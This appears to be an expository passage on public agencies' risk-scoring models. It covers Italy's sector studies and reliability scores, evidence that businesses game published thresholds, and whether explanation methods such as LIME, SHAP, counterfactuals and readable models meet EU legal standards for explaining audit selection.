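Each year a business reported its costs, staff, equipment, premises and location. A linear model for its sector calculated a "presumed revenue" from these facts. A business that declared at least this amount was exempt from audits arising from the system but could still be audited for other reasons. The revenue agency put the model's coefficients in free software, which it released between February and May, before returns were due. A hairdresser could enter the facts, see a presumed revenue of €60,000 and then decide what to declare. The agency thus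 disclosed the variables, the weights and the threshold, which are levels 3 to 5 of the seven.

Di Gregorio, Paradisi and Sartori analyzed 26.7 million of these files from more than 4.7 million businesses. In the files for 2007 to 2010, about 9.6 times as many businesses as expected declared an amount at the threshold or within one percentage point above it. They must have adjusted their declarations rather than their sales, because the year had ended months before they could learn the threshold. This bunching was stronger in provinces and local labor markets with more signs of evasion, and in sectors that sell directly to consumers, where fewer other businesses report the sales.

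Bunching at this threshold can come from people declaring more of their income or less of it. A hairdresser who took in €70,000 and meant to declare €50,000 moves up to €60,000. Another with the same takings, who would have declared €66,000 for fear of an audit, moves down to €60,000. An agency needs to know which movement is larger.

From 2011, the government gradually brought sectors into a "reward regime" that gave compliant businesses more protection from audits and shortened the period for reopening a tax year by one year. To qualify, businesses also had to keep several accounting ratios within normal ranges. The authorities promised to scrutinize businesses that did not qualify more closely. Di Gregorio and colleagues compared sectors that had entered the regime with sectors that had not yet entered, across 155 sectors and ten years.

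Businesses moved toward the threshold from both sides, but the increases outweighed the decreases. Over the six years after a sector entered, reported revenue averaged about 12 percent higher than in the comparison sectors, and gross profit was 16.2 percent higher. The gain in revenue grew from 2.4 percent in the first year to 20.4 percent in the sixth. Reported costs rose by almost as much, possibly because businesses claimed false expenses to offset the extra revenue. Di Gregorio and Paradisi argue that this has limited value because higher costs also raise the presumed revenue.

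The size of these gains is somewhat uncertain. The sample includes only businesses that filed every year for a decade, which were larger and more compliant than average. The comparison also assumes that sectors would otherwise have developed in parallel, though a different statistical method gave a similar pattern.

### Why the Italian result does not settle the case for disclosure

Businesses knew the threshold both before and after the reform. The reform changed how much they gained by reaching it, so the study does not directly compare a published rule with a secret one. The researchers show theoretically that, under certain conditions, each increase in the difference in audit risk at the threshold raises less additional revenue than the one before. Under those conditions, if increasing the difference raised revenue, introducing the smaller original difference must have raised it too.

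One of these conditions is that the extra protection above the threshold is large enough compared with the extra scrutiny below it. Another, in the simplest case, is that the amount firms hide is smaller than the normal spread of incomes among similar firms. Both are plausible, but the second depends on hidden income, which nobody observes.

In the 2022 version of the study, Di Gregorio and Paradisi instead estimated how much firms would report if each believed its risk was the same on both sides of the threshold. They found that disclosure raised reported revenue by 6.3 to 7.7 percent on average.

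Both methods assume that a firm that doesn't know the threshold believes its chance of an audit stays the same however little it reports. In practice, many people under a secret system suspect that an unusually low figure makes an audit more likely. A secret risk score may therefore deter some large lies that a constant risk would not, in which case the Italian estimates overstate the benefit of disclosure. The estimates support publishing a threshold over auditing without any known pattern, but they are weaker evidence against the secret, targeted selection that most agencies use.

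### The scores that replaced them

Since tax year 2018, Italy has given each covered business a reliability score from 1 to 10, in which a high score means low risk. *Gli indici sintetici di affidabilità fiscale* (2025), a guide for businesses and professionals, describes it as an average of two kinds of indicators, some of reliability and some of anomalies. There were 173 versions for different activities in tax year 2025. The revenue agency, the Agenzia delle Entrate, publishes the statistical method as well as the consequences of each score. Agenzia delle Entrate's *Individuazione dei livelli di affidabilità fiscale cui sono riconosciuti i benefici premiali* (2026) sets these levels:

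| Score | Main consequences |
|---|---|
| 9 or more | No adviser's certificate needed to offset VAT credits of up to €70,000 a year; no estimate of total personal income from indirect evidence, within limits |
| 8.5 or more | No tax assessment that rests on simple presumptions |
| 8 or more | One year less for the agency to reopen the return; no certificate needed for VAT credits of up to €50,000 |
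| Between 6 and 8 | None of these benefits |
| 6 or less | The agency takes the score into account when it plans risk-based audits |

Higher scores also bring the benefits of lower ones, and a good two-year average can qualify a business for most of these benefits. Together, the publications and the software cover all seven levels of disclosure, at least for this score. The agency also uses other information to choose audits, so a business that knows its score does not know its chance of being audited.

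Officials trained the French model on random audits, but the Italian scores are based on relationships among the figures that businesses declare. If most businesses in a trade hide some cash sales, the norm omits those sales too. A good score shows that a return looks normal for its sector, which is weaker evidence that it is correct.

### Buying a better score

A business can raise its score by declaring extra income. Suppose a plumber gets 7.6 and finds that declaring another €3,000 would bring the score to 8. At a tax rate of 30 percent, the plumber pays €900 and the agency has one year less to reopen the return. If the plumber was hiding €20,000, the state collects €900 but becomes less likely to find the other €17,000. An honest plumber who had a bad year might also pay €900, on income they never earned.

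The state presents such declarations as people voluntarily reporting income they had hidden, which is one of the scheme's official aims. But the score cannot distinguish the two plumbers. The software also lets people try different figures before they file, and this form of disclosure makes a score easiest to game.

Agenzia delle Entrate's *Indici sintetici di affidabilità fiscale* (2026), a circular to its offices, states that a business loses the benefits if its data turn out to be false, and cites a 2024 ruling by Italy's highest court on the older sector studies. To enforce this, however, officials have to find the false data, and a high score reduces their powers to look. The agency is also replacing some questions with information it already holds, such as whether the person is a pensioner or has a job, but taxpayers can still change these entries in the software.

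The score has begun to affect more than audits. Italy offers small businesses a two-year agreement that fixes their taxable income in advance. The score helps determine the agency's offer, and businesses with higher scores pay a lower tax rate, between 10 and 15 percent, on any agreed increase in income. A business renewing its agreement for 2026 and 2027 cannot declare extra income to improve its 2025 score.

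*Gli Indici Sintetici di Affidabilità Fiscale*, by the finance ministry's Direzione Studi e Ricerche Economico-Fiscali, reports 2,686,494 scored taxpayers for tax year 2024. Of these, 46.7 percent scored 8 or more, up from about 44.7 percent a year earlier. Their average income was €91,082, compared with a calculated average of about €25,500 for the rest. Declared income affects the score, so this gap does not show that the rewards made anyone more honest. The increase in good scores is also hard to interpret, because the ministry regularly revises the formulas and most of the growth came from the professions, while the number of manufacturers with good scores fell.

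According to a trade commentary from Sistema Ratio, tax offices increasingly use scores below 8, combined with unusually low profits, as a starting point for claims of undeclared revenue. If that is right, some businesses scoring between 6 and 8 face more risk than the published rule suggests. Businesses that stop trusting the threshold have less reason to aim for it.

### Warnings about a single mismatch

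Italian businesses receive a simpler disclosure alongside the score. Under Agenzia delle Entrate's *Disposizioni di attuazione dell'articolo 1, commi da 634 a 636* (2025), the agency compares a business's scoring data with earlier returns, registered leases, certificates of payments and other records. It posts possible omissions or anomalies to the business's online tax account and sends an alert. The business or its adviser can send an explanation, or correct the return and pay a reduced penalty.

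An Italian shop that declared no rent despite a registered lease would learn from the notice what looked wrong and could respond before anyone opened an audit. This resembles India's rule for reopened tax years, but the Italian notice comes earlier and invites a correction. The 2025 notices concerned tax year 2023, so they came too late to help a business avoid the same mistake in its 2024 accounts.

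### What nobody has measured

There is good evidence that firms in Spain and Italy adjusted their reported revenue to game a single threshold. The evidence that firms game a model with many variables is much thinner. Italy's sector studies are the nearest case, since presumed revenue depended on staff, costs and premises, and the software contained the weights. A business could therefore have lowered its threshold by, for example, understating its costs. Di Gregorio and Paradisi mention this possibility but leave it out of their model, so their results do not show how often it happened.

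The evidence also covers only taxes. A business owner can choose a revenue figure within a wide range, while a benefit claimant's score may depend mostly on wages and payments that others report. Claimants may also have less access to advisers and software. France's publication of its family-benefit model could eventually provide evidence on claimants, but every household gained access to the code on the same day, so there is no comparison group.

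An agency could run an experiment based on the Uruguayan design. It would send a plain explanation of its model to a randomly chosen group of households, send the others a neutral letter of the same length, and later audit a random sample of both groups. More errors among low-scoring households in the informed group would point to gaming, while fewer would show that the explanation had helped people report correctly.

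## Do explanation methods meet the legal standards?

Sending households a plain explanation of a risk score assumes that the agency can produce one. If the model has a handful of weights, this takes only arithmetic. If it consists of hundreds of decision trees, like Rotterdam's, the agency needs a separate program to work out why a score was high, and the available programs often give different answers. The laws and rulings suggest five tests for the result:

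- It is faithful, meaning that it describes how the model really produced the score, as the EU's highest court required in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.
- People without training in statistics can understand it. Article 86 of the AI Act asks for "clear and meaningful" explanations.
- It is specific to the person, as in the French four-item list, which covers the weights as applied to that person's situation.
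- It helps the person contest the outcome.
- A court or regulator can check whether it is true.

### One recipient, four kinds of explanation

In an invented example, an agency scores benefit recipients with a logistic regression that has four variables:

log-odds = −4 + 0.5 × benefit changes + 0.9 × self-employed partner + 0.7 × child over 19 + 0.1 × monthly benefits in hundreds of euros

One recipient's benefits have changed three times in the past year. She has a self-employed partner and a 20-year-old son at home, and the household receives €1,200 a month. Her log-odds are −4 + 1.5 + 0.9 + 0.7 + 1.2 = 0.3, which is a probability of 57 percent. The agency audits everyone above 50 percent, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.

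A feature attribution divides a score among the variables that produced it. The best-known kind uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The calculation adds the variables one at a time, records how much each changes the prediction, and averages the results over every order. The result therefore doesn't depend on any one order, as the top-up's effect did in the French couple's score. Averaged over all six orders, the top-up adds 16 points, the son about 7 and the non-working partner about 4, which together make up the rise from 10 to 37 percent. SHAP, the most widely used software for this, estimates the average when there are too many orders to try.

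An attribution also needs a comparison group, because a variable can only raise a score relative to some other value. In a weighted sum, each variable's contribution is its weight times the difference between the person's value and the group's average. The average recipient has had 0.5 benefit changes and the variable's weight is 0.5, so the woman's three changes contribute 0.5 × (3 − 0.5) = 1.25. The table compares her first with average recipients and then with recipients whose benefits are about as high as hers and change about as often.

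| Variable | Her value | Average recipients | Her contribution | Similar recipients | Her contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit changes | 3 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Self-employed partner | 1 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.1 | 0.81 |
| Child over 19 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Monthly benefits, €100s | 12 | 5 | 0.70 | 11 | 0.10 |

The main reason for her score is her benefit changes in one comparison and her self-employed partner in the other. Both calculations are correct, and her score is 0.3 in each.

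LIME, another attribution program, makes many slightly altered copies of the person's record and has the model score them. It then fits a simple weighted sum g to those scores by minimizing Σ π(x′) × [f(x′) − g(x′)]², plus a penalty for using many variables (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, 2019). f(x′) is the model's score for an altered copy x′, and π(x′) is larger for copies closer to the person's actual record. Applied to the woman's log-odds, with each variable in its own units, LIME would roughly recover the model's weights: 0.9 for the partner, 0.7 for the son, 0.5 per benefit change and 0.1 per €100. Her benefit amount would rank last, although it ranks third in the comparison with average recipients.

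Programs that produce counterfactual explanations usually look for the smallest change that would have led to a different result. They minimize λ × (f(x′) − 1)² + d(x, x′), where f is now the probability of the outcome the person wants, d is the distance between the real record and the altered one, and λ sets how much reaching that outcome counts. The agency has four accurate explanations to choose from, because any of four changes would have prevented the woman's audit: not having her son at home (log-odds of −0.4, a probability of 40 percent), one fewer benefit change (45 percent), a partner who was not self-employed (35 percent), or benefits below €900 a month.

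A directly readable model needs no extra program to explain it, because anyone with the formula and the woman's file can repeat the calculation. Short decision trees and additive models such as Amsterdam's are also directly readable.

### How often the methods disagree

Data scientists often get conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-two almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count toward a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

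The researchers then compared six explanation methods, in 15 pairs, on a neural network that predicted reoffending from seven facts about a defendant. In 10 of the 15 pairs, the two methods ranked the facts about some defendants in roughly opposite order of importance. The methods disagreed more on German loan data with 20 variables. Disagreement was generally no worse for a logistic regression than for a neural network, and sometimes milder. Explanations would probably conflict even more for a complex model that scores tax returns on hundreds of figures. When the researchers showed people conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, in 86 percent of the answers people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favorite method, or did not know.

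Explanations can also depend on the choice of model. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) trained a linear regression and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on the same diabetes data. The two models agreed on 94 percent of predictions, but SHAP's explanations of the same prediction for the same patient could differ considerably between them. On the German loan data, there were more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person, and fewer than half of those that worked for one model also worked for another. On breast cancer data, SHAP's explanations of a model with 96 percent accuracy were hard to tell apart from its explanations of the same kind of model trained on random labels.

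The law requires an agency to explain the model it used, so it doesn't matter to a claimant that a different model would have a different explanation. The breast cancer result is more serious because it means a plausible chart is no evidence that the model it explains has learned anything.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated variables can be faithful to the model, stable across equally good models and complete (ranking every variable) at once. Benefit data contain many correlated variables, since families with more children receive more money and people's benefits change when they start work. An agency could give up completeness and tell a claimant that two of the reasons for her selection are tied. The paper includes a template for disclosing this kind of instability to practitioners and regulators.

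*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that explanation methods agree more often. But two methods can agree and both be wrong, and an agency that retrained its model to make its letters more consistent might also change whom it audits.

### Why an attribution is poor advice

With a complex model, reducing the factor that contributed most to someone's score may raise the score. Suppose the agency replaced its formula with decision trees that gave the highest scores to people with four benefit changes. A man with five changes would be told that they added a lot to his score, because people with the average of 0.5 changes score far lower than he does. He would probably conclude that fewer changes would have lowered his score, but with four it would have been higher.

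*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and related methods can fail to show whether raising a variable would raise or lower a person's score. In these methods, the variables' contributions always add up to the gap between the person's score and the comparison group's average score. When the model is flexible enough, as ordinary neural networks are, models with the same contributions can behave in opposite ways near the person. Someone who sees only the contributions therefore can't be sure of predicting the direction of the change better than a coin toss would. Even for a very simple family of curved models, the sign of the contribution gave the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time.

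Worst-case results may not hold in typical cases, so the researchers also trained neural networks on five ordinary data sets, including one on credit approvals. SHAP performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. Methods that use only the model's behavior on inputs similar to a person's own, including LIME, sometimes did much better on these data, but there was no way to know in advance when they would.

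The result does not apply to weighted sums, where the exact weights can be calculated from the contributions and the comparison group. It therefore has little effect on the Caf's two logistic regressions but does apply to tax offices that use neural networks. Large collections of decision trees are flexible in a similar way to neural networks, though the experiments did not include them.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly. They calculate that, for ten variables, about 20,000 test records would be enough to detect more than 90 percent of cases in which a small change in one variable noticeably changes the model's output, with no false alarms. Counterfactual explanations also come from running altered records through the model. The statement that the woman would have scored 40 percent without her son is true if the agency got that score by running her altered record.

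### Explanations built to mislead

LIME and SHAP test a model on altered records, many of which describe people who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with a 20-year-old son. Slack and colleagues used this weakness to hide discrimination. They started with a model that labeled criminal defendants as high risk purely because they were Black, and added a detector for artificial records. The combined model used race for real defendants and an irrelevant decoy variable for artificial ones. In tests on defendants' records, the decoy replaced race as the main reason in every LIME explanation and in 84 percent of SHAP explanations. With two decoys, the SHAP figure fell to 67 percent.

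Counterfactual explanations are open to a similar trick. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) trained models on loan and crime data so that men and women, for example, seemed to need equally large changes to get a better result. But after a tiny adjustment to the favored group's data, such as changing a man's age by half a year, the search found changes 2 to 20 times smaller that would give that group a better result. Many programs that generate these explanations search step by step from the person's record and stop at the first good answer, so whoever trains the model can make the search find small changes for one group and miss them for another. Random starting points, fewer variables in the search and simpler models made the programs harder to manipulate.

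A benefit office is unlikely to build a detector for artificial records, and a reviewer could find one by reading the code. Changing one fact in real records, as the reporters did with Rotterdam's model, would probably expose the deception too, since most of the altered records would still look real. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a technical defense.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that explanations produced after the fact are unsuitable for disputes in which the two sides want different things, such as when a bank explains a refusal to a customer who may contest it. An agency explaining why it selected someone for audit is closer to that bank than to developers debugging their own model, who all want the right answer. The agency chooses the method, the settings, the comparison group and which counterfactual to print, and it can defend each choice. An agency in the invented example could tell every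 household about benefit changes and never mention self-employed partners, without saying anything false.

That conclusion is too strong for counterfactuals if the law removes the agency's choice of which ones to disclose. The law could require the agency to list every one-variable change that would have taken the person below the threshold. The woman's list would be four lines long. With hundreds of variables, the list might be too long to read, and for some people no single change would be enough.

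### The case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued since 2019 that organizations should use models people can understand for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain complex ones. As Slack and colleagues summarize her argument, an explanation added afterward may not be faithful to the model, and it shows correlations rather than the original computation. Bordt and colleagues similarly argue that if the law insists on real explainability, agencies cannot use complex models at all.

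One objection to readable models is that they may be less accurate. Krishna and colleagues note that complex models often outperform simpler ones. With a less accurate model, an agency would have to carry out more pointless audits to find the same number of errors, so people would get clearer letters but face more audits. The loss in accuracy varies with the data, and an agency can measure it by testing both kinds of model on the same random audits.

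Critics also question whether readable models help the people who use them. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which supposedly readable models made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's mistakes. A formula with 17 variables, some of them 12-month averages, is readable to a statistician but hardly to most households that the Caf scores. As far as Bordt and colleagues knew in 2022, no one had tested readable models in disputes between opposing parties.

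A score can have several valid explanations even when the model's weights are readable. The woman's score has four counterfactuals and two rankings of reasons, although the model has only four variables. If she has the formula, she can find the explanations that the agency left out, but with a complex model she has only the explanation the agency chose.

Readable models also fail in ways that no explanation reveals, as Amsterdam's did when its errors shifted from one group to another.

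### What claimants, lawyers and officials make of explanations

In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues showed nine legal experts the usual kinds of explanation (SHAP charts, counterfactuals and rules) for a fictional bank's loan refusals, then interviewed six of them. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. Their judgments depended largely on whether an explanation would help the customer exercise a right, and the researchers could not declare any of the methods compliant with the GDPR. The study was small, but if experts on data protection law struggle with a SHAP chart, people who receive one in a letter from a benefit office probably will too.

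An explanation can also lead people to trust a model they shouldn't. *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes an earlier experiment with 41 participants and a bail model that relied on prohibited facts such as race or gender. Participants were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model when it came with a misleading explanation.

Readers may also draw conclusions that a true explanation does not support. In the *Explanation Navigator* study (2026), participants saw a chart about a credit applicant titled "What affected your score". Such a chart does not show whether paying bills on time would raise the score, or which facts matter most for all applicants. Some participants could ask a chatbot about the chart's limits. An agency could explain such limits in one sentence of its letter, for example that the reasons listed are not advice.

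Explanations also go to the officials who receive flagged cases, and a field experiment suggests that they can make those officials' work worse. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports on 156 counselors at a public employment service in an EU country. A model made of many decision trees predicted who would still be unemployed after a year. All the counselors saw its rating and could overrule it. In three of the six job centers, they also saw the six variables that SHAP ranked as most important.

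In 5,728 cases that the model rated as high risk, counselors who saw the reasons for the rating were right 3.5 percentage points less often than those who saw only the rating. When the reasons included a college education, their accuracy fell by a further 10.4 points. Counselors tended to believe that a degree protects people from long unemployment, but the model associated it with higher risk. Most of the extra errors came from counselors who overruled the model. The researchers think the surprising reason drew attention away from the rest of the file.

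With only six centers, the 3.5-point drop could reflect differences between centers. The larger drop is harder to dismiss because it appeared only when one particular reason was on the screen. Audits differ because the official gathers evidence rather than making a forecast. Still, an official who reads that an adult son raised the score might concentrate on the son and miss undeclared income.

Explanations may also have no effect. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (2019) found no significant difference in accuracy or mental effort when people saw SHAP values. Apart from the facts of the case, they relied mostly on the model's confidence score. Agencies can also make it easier for officials to follow the score than to question it. *Better Together?* (2024) reports that the Austrian employment service's system for scoring jobseekers was designed so that counselors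 could override its logistic regression only if they gave a reason.

Familiar wording can at least help officials. *Sibyl* (2021), a tool for child-welfare screeners, labels SHAP contributions "risk factors" and "protective factors" because the screeners already used those terms. A benefit office could not simply copy these labels into its letters, since few parents would accept their son being called a "risk factor".

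Researchers have much less evidence about people who receive letters from tax and benefit agencies. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2025), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, point out that agencies seldom include the reasoning behind automated benefit decisions in their explanations to applicants. Until more agencies do, researchers will have few real letters to test.

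### What a court can verify

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) shows why a judge who sees only decisions and their explanations usually cannot tell whether the explanations are true. An explanation of one person's score holds only for people with very similar records. When a model has many variables, hardly any two people are similar enough for one person's explanation to confirm or contradict another's. Claimants who pooled their letters would therefore be unlikely to catch a false explanation. An examiner needs access to the model, and perhaps to the training data.

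Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner with that access no longer needs the agency's explanations and should test the model directly. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) is somewhat more favorable to explanations, and presents methods that use them to check whether a linear model or decision tree depends on a particular variable. In its experiments, typical explanations in the form of rules greatly reduced the number of queries an examiner needed to check a linear model, although in the worst case such rules were no more useful than the predictions alone.

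In the woman's case, a court with a working copy of the model could enter her record and confirm the 57 percent, then remove her son and confirm the 40 percent. The court would not need to understand the model's inner workings, so this check would also work for a complex model. The agency could supply the copy in confidence. To check a SHAP explanation, the court would also need the comparison group and the settings, and would have to decide whether the agency had chosen them fairly.

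### How the methods compare

In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) rated ten explanation methods against the AI Act. They read Article 86 as requiring an explanation that includes every variable that mattered and no others, stays the same after small changes to the data, and is short. They marked each method from 1 to 5 on several criteria and combined the marks into a score with a maximum of 1, giving resistance to manipulation half the weight of stability. SHAP came first with 0.80, followed by Anchors, which produces if-then rules, with 0.68. By the same formula, LIME gets 0.40 and DiCE, a counterfactual program, gets 0.67, although DiCE has the lowest mark for stability because it can give a different answer each time it runs.

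These marks are expert judgments, not measurements. The researchers started with estimates from ChatGPT and changed all of them after reviewing the literature. They do not regard a high mark as proof of compliance. They gave SHAP full marks for including the right variables, which fits its definition, but Bilodeau and colleagues showed that the contributions it assigns to variables do not necessarily show what would change a model's score. The ranking also leaves out readable models and does not measure whether people understand the explanations.

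The table below rates four approaches against the five legal tests. The ratings of LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals apply when the underlying model is complex.

| Test | LIME | SHAP | Counterfactual | Readable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Poor: a rough approximation that varies between runs | Partial: adds up to the score but can mislead about changes | Good for the change it names, but omits others | Good: the formula is the explanation |
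| Understandable | Partial: a short list of weights | Poor: hard even for legal experts | Partial: one sentence is easy, a table of options is not | Partial: depends on the number of variables |
| Specific to the person | Good | Partial: depends on the comparison group | Good | Good, if the agency fills in the person's figures |
| Useful for contesting | Poor: may name the wrong facts | Partial: points to facts worth checking | Partial: the agency chooses which change to name | Good: the person can check every fact and weight |
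| Checkable by a court | Partial: needs the model and the settings | Partial: also needs the comparison group | Good, with a working copy of the model | Good: needs only arithmetic |

If the model is a weighted sum, SHAP's contributions to the log-odds are exact, and its faithfulness rating rises to good. The comparison group still determines the order of the reasons, so an agency that sends contributions should name that group.

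No approach rates well on all five tests, but an agency can combine approaches. With a readable model, the woman's letter could list her four facts, their weights, the total and the four changes that would each have spared her the audit. If the agency kept the weights secret for fear that people would game the score, it could still send her the facts and the four changes and let a court check the weights in private. With a complex model, checked counterfactuals are the safest choice, and SHAP is better suited to the agency's own developers.

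### An explained score is still not evidence

Even if the agency does all this well and the woman understands exactly why her score was 57 percent, the explanation does not show whether her file contains an error. If the model's probabilities are accurate, about 57 in every 100 households with her figures have one. It is lawful to have a self-employed partner or an adult son at home, and to receive €1,200 a month in benefits that have changed three times. She can correct a wrong fact, but she cannot disprove the 57 percent, because it describes a group of households.

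Some legal scholars want agencies to justify their decisions, which takes more than explaining the model behind them. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) makes this argument with a credit scoring example. For benefits, Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla argue that an explanation must be legally valid as well as interpretable. Three benefit changes may fully explain a household's risk score, but they don't give the agency a legal ground to reclaim money, as undeclared wages from March would.

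When the agency selects a household for audit, it has no such ground yet. It therefore has to justify the check with figures about many households, showing that the variables are relevant and that the model finds enough errors to outweigh the needless audits.

A detailed list of reasons could make matters worse if officials read it as a list of suspicions. French officials already tend to treat selection by the model as grounds for suspicion. An agency can reduce this risk by stating, in the letter and in the official's file, that the score triggered the audit but has no bearing on its result. If the partner's earnings match the file and the son has no income, the household owes nothing, even though the score and its explanation were both correct.
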